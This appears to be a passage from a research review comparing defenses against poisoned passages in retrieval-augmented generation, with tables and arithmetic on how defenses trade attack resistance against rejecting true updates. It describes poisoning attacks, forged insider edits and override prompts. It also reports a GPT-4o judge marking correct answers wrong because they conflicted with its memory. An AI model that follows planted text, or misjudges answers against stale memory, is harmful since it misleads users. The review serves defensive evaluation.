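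Resisting retrieved values that are far from those it learned protects a model from clumsy errors, but the model resists them whether or not they are true. In ClashEval, distance was a good sign that a value was false because the researchers created ten false versions of every true dosage. In a specialist collection, a figure far from the usual one may be right. Doctors treat arthritis with milligrams of methotrexate once a week, while some cancer protocols use grams. A model that has learned the arthritis dose should reject a dose in grams in an arthritis leaflet but not in a cancer protocol, even though the numerical distance is the same.

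Wu and colleagues also tested a simple prior check. They compared the probability of the model's answer from memory with that of its answer from the passage, ranking each against other answers of its kind, and kept the answer that ranked higher. With GPT-4o, this cut the adoption of false values from 61% to 21% of the cases in which memory was right. In the cases where only the passage was right, the share in which the model kept its wrong answer rose from 4% to 17%. (The paper gives all of these rates at half the size, apparently because it divides by both kinds of case together.)

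The check therefore prevented about 39 errors per 100 false passages that contradicted a correct memory, and caused about 13 errors per 100 true passages that contradicted a wrong memory. It reduces errors only if the false passages are more than a third as common as the true ones. That is plausible on a website under attack but unlikely in a hospital's reviewed protocols.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated ClashEval directly on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest experiment is in *Task Matters*, by Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), who included GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. They first identified answers that each model gave consistently when they rephrased the question. They then supplied passages that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly, for example by attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party.

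When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer from memory alone, it repeated its original answer 89% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 34% if the passage plausibly contradicted it and 72% if the contradiction was absurd. Like the models in ClashEval, it was less likely to follow far-fetched text than plausible text. When they told it to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was still about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. Telling a model to follow a hospital's protocol may therefore not be enough if the protocol seems implausible given the model's training, though the model should be more likely to accept an unusual dose than the absurd claims in these passages.

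Developers can strengthen this resistance with a prompt. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 2.5 Flash to override retrieved text that conflicts with established facts. Accuracy on 2,250 questions with altered passages rose from 63.0% to 73.5%. The gain was 21 points when the alteration swapped names, but only about one point when it shifted a date. Such an instruction could backfire in a specialist collection, because the documents often make exceptions to the general rules that the model treats as established facts.

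### Outdated records of software flaws

Security teams identify known software flaws by their numbers in a public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). In *Tug-of-War within A Decade*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that the catalog gained more than 200,000 entries over the past decade and that more than 30,000 of them later changed. A model may therefore remember a version of an entry that is no longer correct.

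The researchers collected older CVE entries that had changed during 2024, kept the 1,060 rated high severity (the introduction gives 1,260), and tested whether models could describe the changes. Their own system uses an improved retriever that gives three-quarters of the weight to exact word matches, because entries with neighboring CVE numbers often have similar descriptions. Preference training then teaches the model to favor the new version of an entry over the old one. The table shows answer correctness on a scale from 0 to 1.

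| Setup | Model | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Five general models | 0.29 to 0.36 |
| Preference training only | Llama 3 8B; Mistral 8B | 0.26; 0.24 |
| Basic retrieval | GPT-4o-mini | 0.28 |
| Improved retrieval | GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
| Improved retrieval and preference training | Llama 3 8B; Mistral 8B | 0.83; 0.88 |

Basic retrieval failed because it almost never found the right entry. Its recall, the share of the correct answer that the retrieved text supported, was 0.01. Nearly all of the improvement came from fixing retrieval. GPT-4o-mini had no special training, yet it answered well once it had better records, so outdated memory doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle. It is unclear how much preference training contributed, because the researchers tested it on different models.

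Preference training is the opposite of a prior check, since it trains a model to rely on the document over its memory. The researchers could do this safely because they took every record from official sources, and they didn't test an attack. A model trained this way would presumably also rely on a forged update, so its safety depends on keeping forgeries out of the collection.

### Controlling the collection instead

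An organization can often vouch for its own documents, which nobody can do for the web. Access control limits who can add or edit them. A provenance record shows who wrote each document, who approved it and which version it replaced. In the earlier examples, it would show that the hospital approved its antibiotic policy and that the new cancer guideline replaced the old one.

Memory is also of little help on private subjects. Suppose a model can answer 10% of the questions about a private collection from memory. With *R* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.9, the earlier formula for a strict check gives a break-even attack rate of 97%. If the model can't answer any of them, the check never has a net benefit. If the model reports having no answer from memory, the check does no harm but gives no protection either.

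The main objection to relying on a text's origin is that some attackers have permission to edit. A dishonest employee could replace a supplier's bank details with their own, and a thief with a pharmacist's password could raise a maximum dose. Access control would allow both changes, and the record of origin would show an authorized account.

This is a good reason not to trust origin alone, but a weak reason to restore the prior check. The model can't detect the switch in bank details because it never learned the supplier's real ones. It may have learned something about doses, but in the olanzapine example it rejected 300 mg and accepted 45 mg, which is 50% above the true limit and the kind of figure an insider who knows the field would choose.

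Stricter editing rules address these attacks more directly. If a second person must approve every change to a dose or a bank account, one dishonest employee or one stolen password is not enough to make a false change. A log of edits also lets the organization find and reverse everything changed from a compromised user account. These rules take staff time, and two employees working together could still get around them.

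Editing rules also can't cover everything in a private collection, which may include emails, support requests and supplier files that outsiders wrote. For these, the system can use a document's origin to decide what it can be evidence for. For example, the system could accept a dose from the approved protocols but never from an email.

The model's memory may still be useful for flagging passages for review. If a dose is ten times the model's own estimate, the system can keep the passage and show a pharmacist both the discrepancy and the source. Wrongly flagging a cancer protocol would then take up a few minutes of the pharmacist's time, instead of removing the correct answer. The workload would depend on how often the flags were wrong. That rate can't be estimated for medical, legal or company documents from the tests of TrustRAG, TRIS and RADAR described so far, because they used public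 questions on general subjects.

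## Accuracy gained under attack and lost without it

A test that uses only planted passages can show what a method gains by relying on the model's memory, but not what it loses when the passages are true. In two experiments that tested the same methods on planted and true passages, the losses were larger than the gains.

### Two methods with opposite preferences

Universal self-consistency (USC) chooses among several answers from the same model. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* for tasks such as summarizing, where a program can't count votes because good answers rarely match word for word. The model answers the same question several times, usually eight, with some randomness. The system then puts all the answers into one prompt and tells the model to pick the most consistent one. This procedure doesn't favor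 the model's memory over retrieved text, so if most of the answers repeat a planted passage, the model picks the planted answer.

Dai and colleagues adapted USC to RAG by generating five responses that could draw on both the retrieved text and the model's knowledge. Their results suggest that this version favored the model's knowledge, but they don't report how many of the five responses came from each source.

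Opinion-based prompting (OPIN) favors the passage over the model's memory. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present the passage as a quotation from a narrator called Bob and ask the model what the answer is "in Bob's opinion". A model can answer "Who heads Apple?" from memory, but it has no memory of Bob's opinions, so it has to use the passage.

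The table shows the accuracy of both methods in tests by Dai and colleagues. The RealTimeQA questions came with true evidence, the HotpotQA questions came with poisoned evidence, and ConflictBank contains invented facts with future dates.

| Model | Method | RealTimeQA | Poisoned HotpotQA | ConflictBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Undefended | 72.5% | 44.4% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | USC | 26.25% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
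| GPT-3.5-turbo | OPIN | 76.25% | 23.47% | 48.0% |
| Qwen 72B | Undefended | 70.25% | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| Qwen 72B | USC | 28.75% | 76.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen 72B | OPIN | 75.95% | 32.65% | 42.2% |

With GPT-3.5-turbo, USC gained 26 points on poisoned HotpotQA and lost 46 on the news. On a mix of the two sets, it would beat the undefended system only if more than about 64% of the questions were poisoned. With Qwen, that threshold is about 74%. OPIN with GPT-3.5-turbo gained about 4 points on the news, which could be chance, and lost 21 on the poisoned questions. It would beat the undefended system only if fewer than about 15% of the questions were poisoned.

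The two sets are extreme cases. The models received the correct answer to every poisoned HotpotQA question as their "memory", while the RealTimeQA questions were too recent for them to have learned the answers. A model that knew only some of the answers would gain less from USC under attack. The sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the reversal is better evidence of which source each method prefers than of how much accuracy that preference would lose in use.

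USC's scores on the news questions may be close to chance. Dai and colleagues had models choose among four options in their own question set. If they did the same with RealTimeQA, a model that ignored the evidence would score about 25% by guessing.

The ConflictBank results show why USC can't simply learn to make an exception for recent events. Passages in both RealTimeQA and ConflictBank describe events dated after the model's training, but the RealTimeQA passages are true and the ConflictBank passages are false. USC did badly on RealTimeQA and well on ConflictBank because it kept to the older answer in both.

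A single overall score can hide this trade-off. Dai and colleagues built a set with almost equal numbers of questions that call for memory and questions that call for the passage. With GPT-3.5-turbo, USC scored 65.5% on it and OPIN scored 63.9%, although the two methods behave in opposite ways elsewhere.

Some methods in the same comparison avoided most of the trade-off. With GPT-3.5-turbo, InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the passages lead to an answer, beat the undefended system on both the news (74.4%) and poisoned HotpotQA (57.3%). RobustRAG, which processes each passage separately and then combines keywords, gained 20 points on the poisoned questions but lost 7 on the news. Astute RAG and TrustRAG did not lose accuracy on the news. On poisoned HotpotQA, they scored 43.4% and 40.0% with GPT-3.5-turbo, no better than the undefended system, and gained about five or six points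 with Qwen.

### Context-Driven Decomposition

A cleaner comparison keeps the question fixed and changes only the passage. Chen and colleagues did this in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, the May 2026 paper that also tested the prompt telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to override text that conflicts with established facts. Their main method, Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD), is a single prompt with five steps. Applied to the true report about Apple, it would go like this:

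1. The model extracts the answer that the passage implies, John Ternus.
2. It states the answer from its own knowledge, Tim Cook.
3. It compares the two and finds a conflict.
4. It isolates the claim behind the conflict, that Ternus took over on September 1, and judges whether this violates established history or science.
5. It resolves the conflict and gives the answer it considers most reliable.

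Step 4 works well for a claim such as "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", which established science contradicts. It can't distinguish a true report of a handover at Apple from a forged one, and a careless model would treat Cook's position as established history and reject the true report. The prompt doesn't mention that the model's knowledge has an end date. The model also gives its own answer in step 2 with the passage in view, so the passage may influence that answer. TRIS collects the prior without any retrieved text.

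Chen and colleagues took 2,250 questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Each question had a clean passage and an altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash both altered the passages and answered the questions, which the researchers acknowledge could bias the results. They compared CDD with a standard prompt that tells the model to answer from the passage.

| Prompt | Clean passages | Altered passages | Harmonic mean |
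|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 84.9% | 63.0% | 72.3% |
| CDD | 67.2% | 78.1% | 72.2% |

The harmonic mean of two accuracies *a* and *b* is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low if either is low. By this measure, the prompts did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.53). CDD added about 340 correct answers on the altered passages and lost about 400 on the clean ones.

The tie depends on giving clean and altered passages equal weight. If *x* is the share of questions with an altered passage, CDD has the higher overall accuracy only when

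15.1*x* > 17.7(1 − *x*),

which means *x* must be above about 54%. If only 1% of questions had an altered passage, the standard prompt would score 84.7% and CDD 67.3%.

Outdated memory probably explains little of the clean loss, because most of these questions concern settled facts. More likely, Gemini didn't know many of the answers. Without any passage, it answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly, so clean retrieval added about 40 points. CDD lost 44% of that gain. Some of the loss may also come from the five-step format. When the researchers replaced the steps with empty ones, such as restating the question and listing names, accuracy on altered passages fell to 40.1%, well below the standard prompt's. They suspect that part of that drop comes from answers the scoring program couldn't read. They didn't report the empty version's score on clean passages, so the format's effect on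 clean accuracy is unknown.

CDD's 78.1% on altered passages can't come from falling back on memory alone, because the model can answer only 44.7% of questions from memory. Chen and colleagues think that many altered passages still contained other clues to the right answer, and that the scoring sometimes credited partial or hedged replies. An attacker who writes a passage from scratch has no reason to leave such clues, so CDD might gain less against the kind of poisoning described earlier.

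The gain also depended on what the alteration changed.

| Alteration | Standard RAG | CDD |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 58.4% | 88.0% |
| Logical contradiction | 56.0% | 83.2% |
| Shifted date | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Distracting evidence | 68.8% | 69.9% |

The last two differences are within the margin of error. Dates often distinguish a true update from an old or forged one, but CDD hardly helped with them. The simpler prompt to override conflicting text reached 73.5% on altered passages overall, and the five steps added less than five points. Chen and colleagues don't give the simpler prompt's accuracy on clean passages, which might be better than CDD's.

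CDD had its largest gain on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. When the only passage stated the most common misconception, the standard prompt scored 15.0% and CDD scored 62.0%. These questions suit the method because their correct answers have long been widely published. The test had no version with true passages.

Chen and colleagues present CDD as a diagnostic rather than a universal defense for working systems. Its written steps are meant to show whether an answer came from the passage, from memory or from an explanation invented afterwards. To test whether the steps affect the answer, the researchers inserted a sentence saying there was no conflict and the model would trust the passage completely. Gemini's accuracy on altered passages fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The accuracy of three Claude models barely changed, so their written steps may be a poor guide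 to how they reached their answers.

The Claude models also gained much less from CDD on altered passages. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 79.0% to 81.2%, Sonnet 4.6 from 76.0% to 80.6% and Opus 4.6 from 79.4% to 82.0%. The researchers didn't test them on clean passages, so the 18-point loss was measured only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But even if half of all passages were altered, a three-point loss on clean ones would outweigh Opus's 2.6-point gain.

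### When the task decides which source is right

These experiments assume that the right answer is the true one. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues kept the conflict the same and varied the task the model had to do. One of their questions is about the most common occupation in a place called Kodimunai. One source gives fishing, while another lists fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. Suppose a model believes the first answer and receives the passage with the second. The list is correct if the model is told to answer only from the passage, and fishing is correct if it is told to ignore the passage and use memory. If it must combine both sources, it should report both answers and the disagreement.

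The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from 2024, gave exactly the expected answer. The last column covers passages that contradict the model and explain why their answer is right.

| Task | Passage agrees | Passage contradicts | Passage contradicts and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passage | 78.8% | 47.2% | 57.4% |
| Use only memory | 82.8% | 48.5% | 28.1% |
| Combine both | 83.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

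The added explanation raised accuracy by 10 points when the model was supposed to follow the passage and lowered it by 20 when the model was supposed to resist it. The conflict had little effect when the model only had to copy the relevant sentence, so the model could find the contradictory claim but had trouble deciding whether to follow it.

A system that shows users a disagreement instead of settling it has to combine both sources. None of the five open-weight models in the study gave exactly the right pair of answers more than 2.1% of the time when a plausible passage contradicted them. GPT-5.2 scored higher, at 59.7%, but it was tested with one passage on each side and on a more lenient measure that gives partial credit.

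Newer models respond strongly to instructions about which source to use. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 100 PopQA questions, each with a one-sentence document containing a false answer. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five followed the document essentially every time. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false document on 6% of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 12%, Llama 4 Maverick on 51% and DeepSeek V3 on 71%.

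GPT-5.2 ignored plausible passages much less often in the *Task Matters* experiment, keeping its own answer only 34% of the time. Those passages were harder to set aside than a one-sentence falsehood about who directed a film. They were longer and came from real sources, and the questions had more than one defensible answer. The prompt also lacked an explicit warning about errors.

Every document in the 100-question test was false, so following fewer of them looks like pure improvement. The same instruction would presumably also make GPT-5.5 ignore many true updates, but its 6% rate of following false documents doesn't show how many.

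Asking for the model's own answer first, as TRIS does, can also change whether the model accepts a false document. Given a false document and no instruction about sources, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 98% of 450 questions. When it had answered in an earlier turn and then received the document as a new source that disagreed, the rate fell to 84%. It fell most for well-known subjects, to 71%. A system that collects the model's answer in the same conversation may therefore make the model more resistant to false documents before the system runs any check.

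### What invented falsehoods measure

Most of these tests are counterfactual, meaning that researchers replace a true answer in a passage with an invented one. If the model repeats the invented answer, that counts as a failure in research on poisoning but a success in research on faithfulness to a given text.

Zhou and colleagues tested OPIN in the second way, although their motive was true updates. Their opening example is a passage that names Elon Musk as Twitter's chief executive, which a GPT-3.5 model disregarded in favor of Jack Dorsey. To measure such stubbornness, they selected Natural Questions items that the model answered correctly from memory and replaced the answer in each passage with a random one of the same type. They then computed the memorization ratio,

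*M* = *o* / (*o* + *s*),

where *o* is the share of replies containing the original answer and *s* the share containing the substitute. Lower is better, and zero means the model never kept to its memory when it gave one of the two answers.

| Prompt | Original (true) answer | Substitute (false) answer | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.1% | 59.0% | 35.2% |
| OPIN | 9.8% | 79.4% | 11.0% |
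| OPIN with instructions and counterfactual examples | 2.8% | 90.9% | 3.0% |

A security researcher would see a severe failure in the same table, because the attack success rate rises from 59% to 91% and accuracy falls to 3%. Both readings are correct about the model's behavior, but they differ on whether the model should have followed the passage.

Developers also train models to defer to the text they are given. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) describes training tasks with passages that contradict common sense, so that a model can't succeed by relying only on what it has learned. This training is useful for a system that summarizes contracts, but it could make planted text more effective in a system that searches the open web.

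Counterfactual tests measure how readily a model gives up its own answer when a passage contradicts it. This matters for true updates because a model that never gives up its answer can't accept a correction. Tests built on invented facts also stay useful longer, because new models soon learn real updates from their training data, and questions about those updates then stop producing conflicts.

But a system that readily changes its answer can't necessarily tell when it should. Suppose a system follows a share *t* of the true passages that contradict its memory and a share *f* of the false ones. A counterfactual test measures only *f*. A method that trusts memory more will usually lower both, and a low *f* can occur with a *t* of 90% or 10%. The method has become better at distinguishing true from false only if the gap *t* − *f* has widened. ClashEval reports both shares, which makes it more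 informative than a larger test containing only falsehoods would be.

Tests that use invented falsehoods can overestimate or underestimate how readily models accept corrections. Jeripity Venkata contrasts two earlier studies. In one, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. In the other, researchers wrote fluent false passages, and models followed them about 96% of the time. A swapped name often clashes with the rest of its passage, which gives the model a reason to reject it. A real news report doesn't have that clash, so tests with swapped names probably exaggerate how often models would reject true updates.

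Testing only questions that the model answers correctly may also exaggerate its resistance. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the document's answer on 83% of the questions it had got wrong from memory, but on only 57% of those it had got right. Outdated answers may be harder to correct than ordinary mistakes, however. The statement that Tim Cook heads Apple appears many thousands of times in a model's training data, so the model may keep that answer as often as it keeps a correct one.

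OPIN's results suggest that gains on tests with invented answers are only loosely connected to gains on tests with true news. It cut the memorization ratio on invented answers by about two-thirds, but improved GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on true news by less than four points. Without OPIN, the model already followed most true reports, so there was little reliance on memory left to remove.

A model that scores answers can also rely on its own memory. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether free-text answers matched a reference answer, and compared its verdicts with those of two human annotators on 50 examples. The annotators agreed with each other more closely (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement) than GPT-4o agreed with them (0.79). In some of the disputed cases, GPT-4o marked an answer wrong because it conflicted with the model's own memory, even though the answer matched the passage. A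 judge with outdated memory could likewise mark a correct answer wrong when the passage contains a true update.

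## Costs that standard evaluations miss

A defense can delete many true passages without losing accuracy in a test, because the model may have learned the answers in training. This is likely with Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which came out between 2016 and 2019. Many of their questions are about well-known facts that later models have had plenty of chances to learn.

### Questions the model can already answer

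The TrustRAG paper also reports closed-book accuracy, so readers can see how much retrieval adds. The table shows Zhou and colleagues' scores for three 2024 models without an attack. Each cell gives accuracy from memory alone, then with undefended retrieval, then with TrustRAG.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 70% / 69% / 69% | 57% / 78% / 78% | 70% / 82% / 82% |
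| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 71% / 82% | 38% / 71% / 74% | 75% / 79% / 85% |
| GPT-4o | 76% / 76% / 84% | 64% / 82% / 84% | 80% / 81% / 89% |

On Natural Questions, retrieval changed accuracy by at most one point. A defense could have deleted every passage and left the model to answer from memory with almost no loss of accuracy, so overall accuracy on this set can't reveal false rejections. The same is true of GPT-4o on MS MARCO.

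HotpotQA looks like a harder test because retrieval added between 18 and 33 points there. TrustRAG kept the whole gain, which is good evidence that it wasn't simply ignoring the passages. However, the models may be able to answer more of these questions from memory than their closed-book scores indicate. When the attacker planted five passages per HotpotQA question, the planted passages made up 98.6% of what the system retrieved. TrustRAG's filter removed nearly all of them, leaving almost no text to answer from. Mistral-Nemo still got 75% of the questions right, which is 18 points above its closed-book score and only three below its score without an attack.

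Llama and GPT-4o show the same pattern, with 67% and 81%. Models may recall more when they write down what they know before answering, or genuine text may have reached them in some way the paper doesn't describe. If memory explains the pattern, HotpotQA also can reveal little of any loss.

Zhou and colleagues found that TrustRAG's accuracy generally rises with model size, which they attribute partly to larger models' more informative internal knowledge. On MS MARCO with no attack, TrustRAG scored 50% with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 87% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Of the models tested, the small one comes closest to a model facing unfamiliar questions. They don't report its score without TrustRAG on this dataset, so it isn't clear whether TrustRAG helped or hurt it.

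### What memory contributes to TrustRAG

One experiment in the same paper removes the step where the model writes down what it knows. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, with no attack and with one planted passage among the five retrieved.

| Condition | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, undefended | 71% | 71% | 79% |
| No attack, TrustRAG without the memory statement | 64% | 67% | 75% |
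| No attack, full TrustRAG | 82% | 74% | 85% |
| One planted passage, TrustRAG without the memory statement | 50% | 51% | 54% |
| One planted passage, full TrustRAG | 82% | 66% | 83% |

Without the memory statement, TrustRAG lowered benign accuracy on all three sets, by seven, four and four points. With the statement, accuracy was eleven, three and six points higher than the undefended system's. Zhou and colleagues conclude that TrustRAG does not degrade performance even when nobody is attacking. That is true of these averages, but the rest of the pipeline seems to lower accuracy, and the model's memory more than makes up for this on questions the model can answer without retrieval.

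When the model's memory is wrong, stating it can't offset any of the loss. The statement would also contradict the true passages, so the loss could exceed the four to seven points measured without the statement.

The evidence is strongest for Natural Questions. If each set had 100 questions, the number the paper gives for its timing tests, chance would rarely produce the rise from 64% to 82% (*p* ≈ 0.004). Chance could easily produce the rise on HotpotQA (*p* ≈ 0.28), and the rise on MS MARCO is borderline (*p* ≈ 0.08). There is also an error elsewhere in this experiment's unattacked results. For the version without conflict resolution, the HotpotQA and MS MARCO scores are swapped relative to the paper's main results.

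The experiment probably understates how much TrustRAG depends on memory, because the model that writes the final answer can still use its memory without the written statement. With five planted passages per HotpotQA question, the version without the statement scored 69%, slightly more than it scored with no attack. Almost no genuine text was left after filtering, so the model was presumably answering from memory.

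A defense that consults memory can still help when closed-book accuracy is very low. On RAMDocs, a dataset with ambiguous names and some false documents, Llama 3.3 70B answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly from memory. Undefended retrieval raised this to 32.6%, and TrustRAG, which consults memory, raised it to 39.6%. But some of the gain may come from rejecting the false documents, and the 5.8% figure doesn't separate wrong answers from incomplete ones. For a question about a shared name, a model may recall one valid answer and omit the others, which is less dangerous than confidently recalling a false one.

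### A defense that raises accuracy without an attack

Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed *SeCon-RAG* to keep useful text that they say earlier filters lose. A language model extracts the entities, purpose and relationships in each passage. The system first removes only the passages that two filters both flag. One filter uses clustering, and the other compares passages with ten documents that the researchers verified by hand. The model then judges whether each remaining passage fits the question, the other passages and, in a prior check, the model's own knowledge.

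Without an attack, SeCon-RAG beat the undefended system in all 15 combinations of five models and three question sets, by 5 to 22 points and about 12 on average. Si and colleagues take this as evidence that the defense doesn't degrade benign performance. Since there was no planted text to remove, the gain must have another cause, such as removing irrelevant passages, using the model's memory or prompting the model differently. Their main results don't include closed-book scores, which would help to separate these explanations.

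The highest score is also hard to explain. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, accuracy on MS MARCO rose from 84% to 98%. Zhou and colleagues measured 70% from memory on MS MARCO with what appears to be the same model. If errors of memory and errors of retrieval were independent, at least one of the two would be right on

1 − 0.30 × 0.16 ≈ 95%

of the questions. Hard questions tend to defeat both, so the real figure is probably lower. Even a system that always chose the better source would then fall short of 98%. The two papers may have used different questions or scoring, but a gain this large needs an explanation before anyone treats it as proof that filtering is harmless.

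### Two meanings of clean accuracy

Si and colleagues use "clean" for results without an attack, while Munir and colleagues also use it for accuracy under attack. Both papers report a clean score for TrustRAG on Natural Questions, but the scores are not directly comparable. The 86% from Si and colleagues is accuracy without an attack, using GPT-4o, while the 74% from Munir and colleagues is accuracy under attack, using GPT-3.5-turbo. Zhou and colleagues define accuracy as performance "under normal conditions" but also report it under attack.

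The main TRIS results include a score without an attack only for the undefended system. Munir and colleagues compare this with the defended system's score under attack and call the difference the remaining gap. That gap combines the effect of attacks that still succeed with any harm done by the filtering. The earlier formula for trusting retrieved text, *R*(1 − *s*), can roughly separate the two. If *R* is the undefended score without an attack and *s* is the attack success rate that remains with TRIS, the formula predicts what accuracy under attack would be if the filtering itself did no harm.

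| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Attack success rate with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Predicted accuracy if filtering does no harm | 74% | 64% | 79% |
| Reported accuracy of TRIS under attack | 74% | 58% | 76% |

The implied loss from filtering is zero, six and three points. With 100 questions per set, none of these differs clearly from zero, so the missing benign scores probably wouldn't show a large loss on these benchmarks.

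Standard evaluations could hide a loss on less familiar questions, because GPT-3.5-turbo answered some of the test questions without the right passage. In a separate analysis of Natural Questions, the fifty retrieved passages included the one marked as correct for only 68% of the questions, yet the undefended system got 76% right. Unless other passages supplied the answer, the system answered at least eight of every hundred questions correctly from memory or by luck.

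That 68% could have measured false rejection directly if the researchers had recomputed it after filtering. They report the same figure for the clean collection, the poisoned one and the one defended by TRIS, and conclude that TRIS reorders passages without discarding them. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with another test, in which TRIS's clustering layer removed 17 passages per question. The figure more likely describes the passages before any deletion.

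A low attack success rate can also hide poor accuracy. In a small test with 6 to 20 planted passages per question, the attack succeeded against TRIS on only 4% of questions, which Munir and colleagues cite as evidence of its robustness. But accuracy was between 44% and 48%, so about half of the answers were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted.

### Filters that delete text when nobody is attacking

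Some defenses have a drawback that can be found from their formulas, without an experiment. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which doesn't consult the model's memory. For questions that a single passage can answer, RAGDefender splits the retrieved passages into two clusters and estimates how many are planted. Let *n* be the number of passages and *m* the size of the smaller cluster. The estimate is *m* if at most half of the passages contain most of the important terms, and *n* − *m* otherwise. RAGDefender then deletes that many passages, choosing those most similar to each other.

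Because *m* is at least one, the method as defined deletes something on every such question. Suppose a search about Apple's chief executive returns ten genuine reports of the handover to John Ternus. Eight of them share most of the important terms, and the two clusters contain seven and three reports. The estimate is 10 − 3 = 7, so the system deletes seven true reports.

Kim and colleagues designed the method for a situation in which every planted passage reaches the prompt. In their main result, on Natural Questions with four planted passages for each genuine one, the attack success rate against Gemini fell from 89% to 2%. A result like this does not measure what happens to the ten genuine reports.

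Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, take a different approach, in which the model answers once with all the passages and then again with each passage left out. They score passage *i* by

*A*ᵢ = (1 − *s*ᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, Δ*H*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and Δ*H*ᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. Their main experiments remove the single passage with the highest score. The filter brought the attack success rate on Natural Questions to zero.

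The score detects a planted passage because the passage must change the answer to succeed, but a true update must change the answer too. If one report names Ternus and the other passages are old articles about Tim Cook, removing the report changes the answer from Ternus to Cook. It probably also makes the model more certain, since the remaining passages all agree with its memory. Both terms of the score would then mark the only correct passage for deletion. Kumar and colleagues recognize that correct and poisoned passages can both be important to an answer, but they expect only the removal of a poisoned one to make the model more stable.

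### Six evaluations compared

The table compares how researchers tested six defenses. Each defense either uses the model's own knowledge or was compared by its researchers with a method that does. The table doesn't cover the whole field. CDD stands for Context-Driven Decomposition, the five-step prompt that substantially reduced performance on clean passages.

| Defense | Main question sets | Benign accuracy reported? | Recent facts or rare entities? | Questions |
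|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astute RAG | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, BioASQ | Yes | Rare entities, in PopQA | 1,042 in total |
| CDD | HotpotQA, Natural Questions, FEVER | Yes, for Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 2,250 in total |
| RADAR | RealTimeQA, Natural Questions, TriviaQA | Yes, for DeepSeek | News, of unstated date | Scores on the news fit 100 |
| SeCon-RAG | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO | Yes | Not in the main results | Unattacked scores fit 100 |
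| TrustRAG | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO | Yes | No dedicated set | Scores fit 100 per set |
| TRIS | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO | No | Ten recent events | 100 per set |

Of the six evaluations, only the one in the TRIS paper omits benign accuracy, so the choice of questions is the more common problem. The two evaluations that tested a method on many rare or recent facts had very different results. Astute RAG improved accuracy for most models on PopQA but lost 40 points on the news questions with DeepSeek, a loss that testing on PopQA alone would have missed.

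### How an average hides the questions that matter

Even when a defended system is tested without an attack, its overall score can't show how it did on the questions the model gets wrong from memory. With Llama on Natural Questions, closed-book accuracy was 70%, undefended retrieval scored 71% and TrustRAG scored 82%. The table gives two invented breakdowns of 100 questions that match these published totals. In both, the model answers 70 questions correctly from memory.

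| | Memory right (70 questions) | Memory wrong or withheld (30 questions) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, undefended | 50 | 21 | 71 |
| Case A, defended | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Case B, undefended | 56 | 15 | 71 |
| Case B, defended | 66 | 16 | 82 |

The published averages are consistent with both case A, where the defense loses nearly half of the correct answers that retrieval supplied when the model's memory failed, and case B, where it loses none on balance.

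The difference would matter on less familiar questions. If the model could answer only 20% of them from memory and accuracy within each group stayed the same, the defense would lower overall accuracy from 70% to 52% in case A but raise it from 56% to 62% in case B.

### A test that would show the losses

A better test would compare results on the same questions with and without the defense, and with and without an attack, and keep the groups separate.

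1. Choose questions about familiar facts, facts that changed after the model's cutoff, rare entities and private documents.
2. Ask the model each question without retrieved text, in the same form that the defense uses, and sort the questions by whether the answer is right, wrong or withheld.
3. Retrieve passages once and save them, so that every run uses the same text. Mark each genuine passage as giving the correct answer, giving a mistaken or outdated one, or not answering.
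4. Run every question in four conditions: undefended without an attack, defended without an attack, undefended with planted passages, and defended with planted passages.
5. For each condition and each group from step 2, report the shares of correct answers, attacker's answers and everything else.
6. Count the correct genuine passages that the defense rejected and the planted passages that it kept, again by group.

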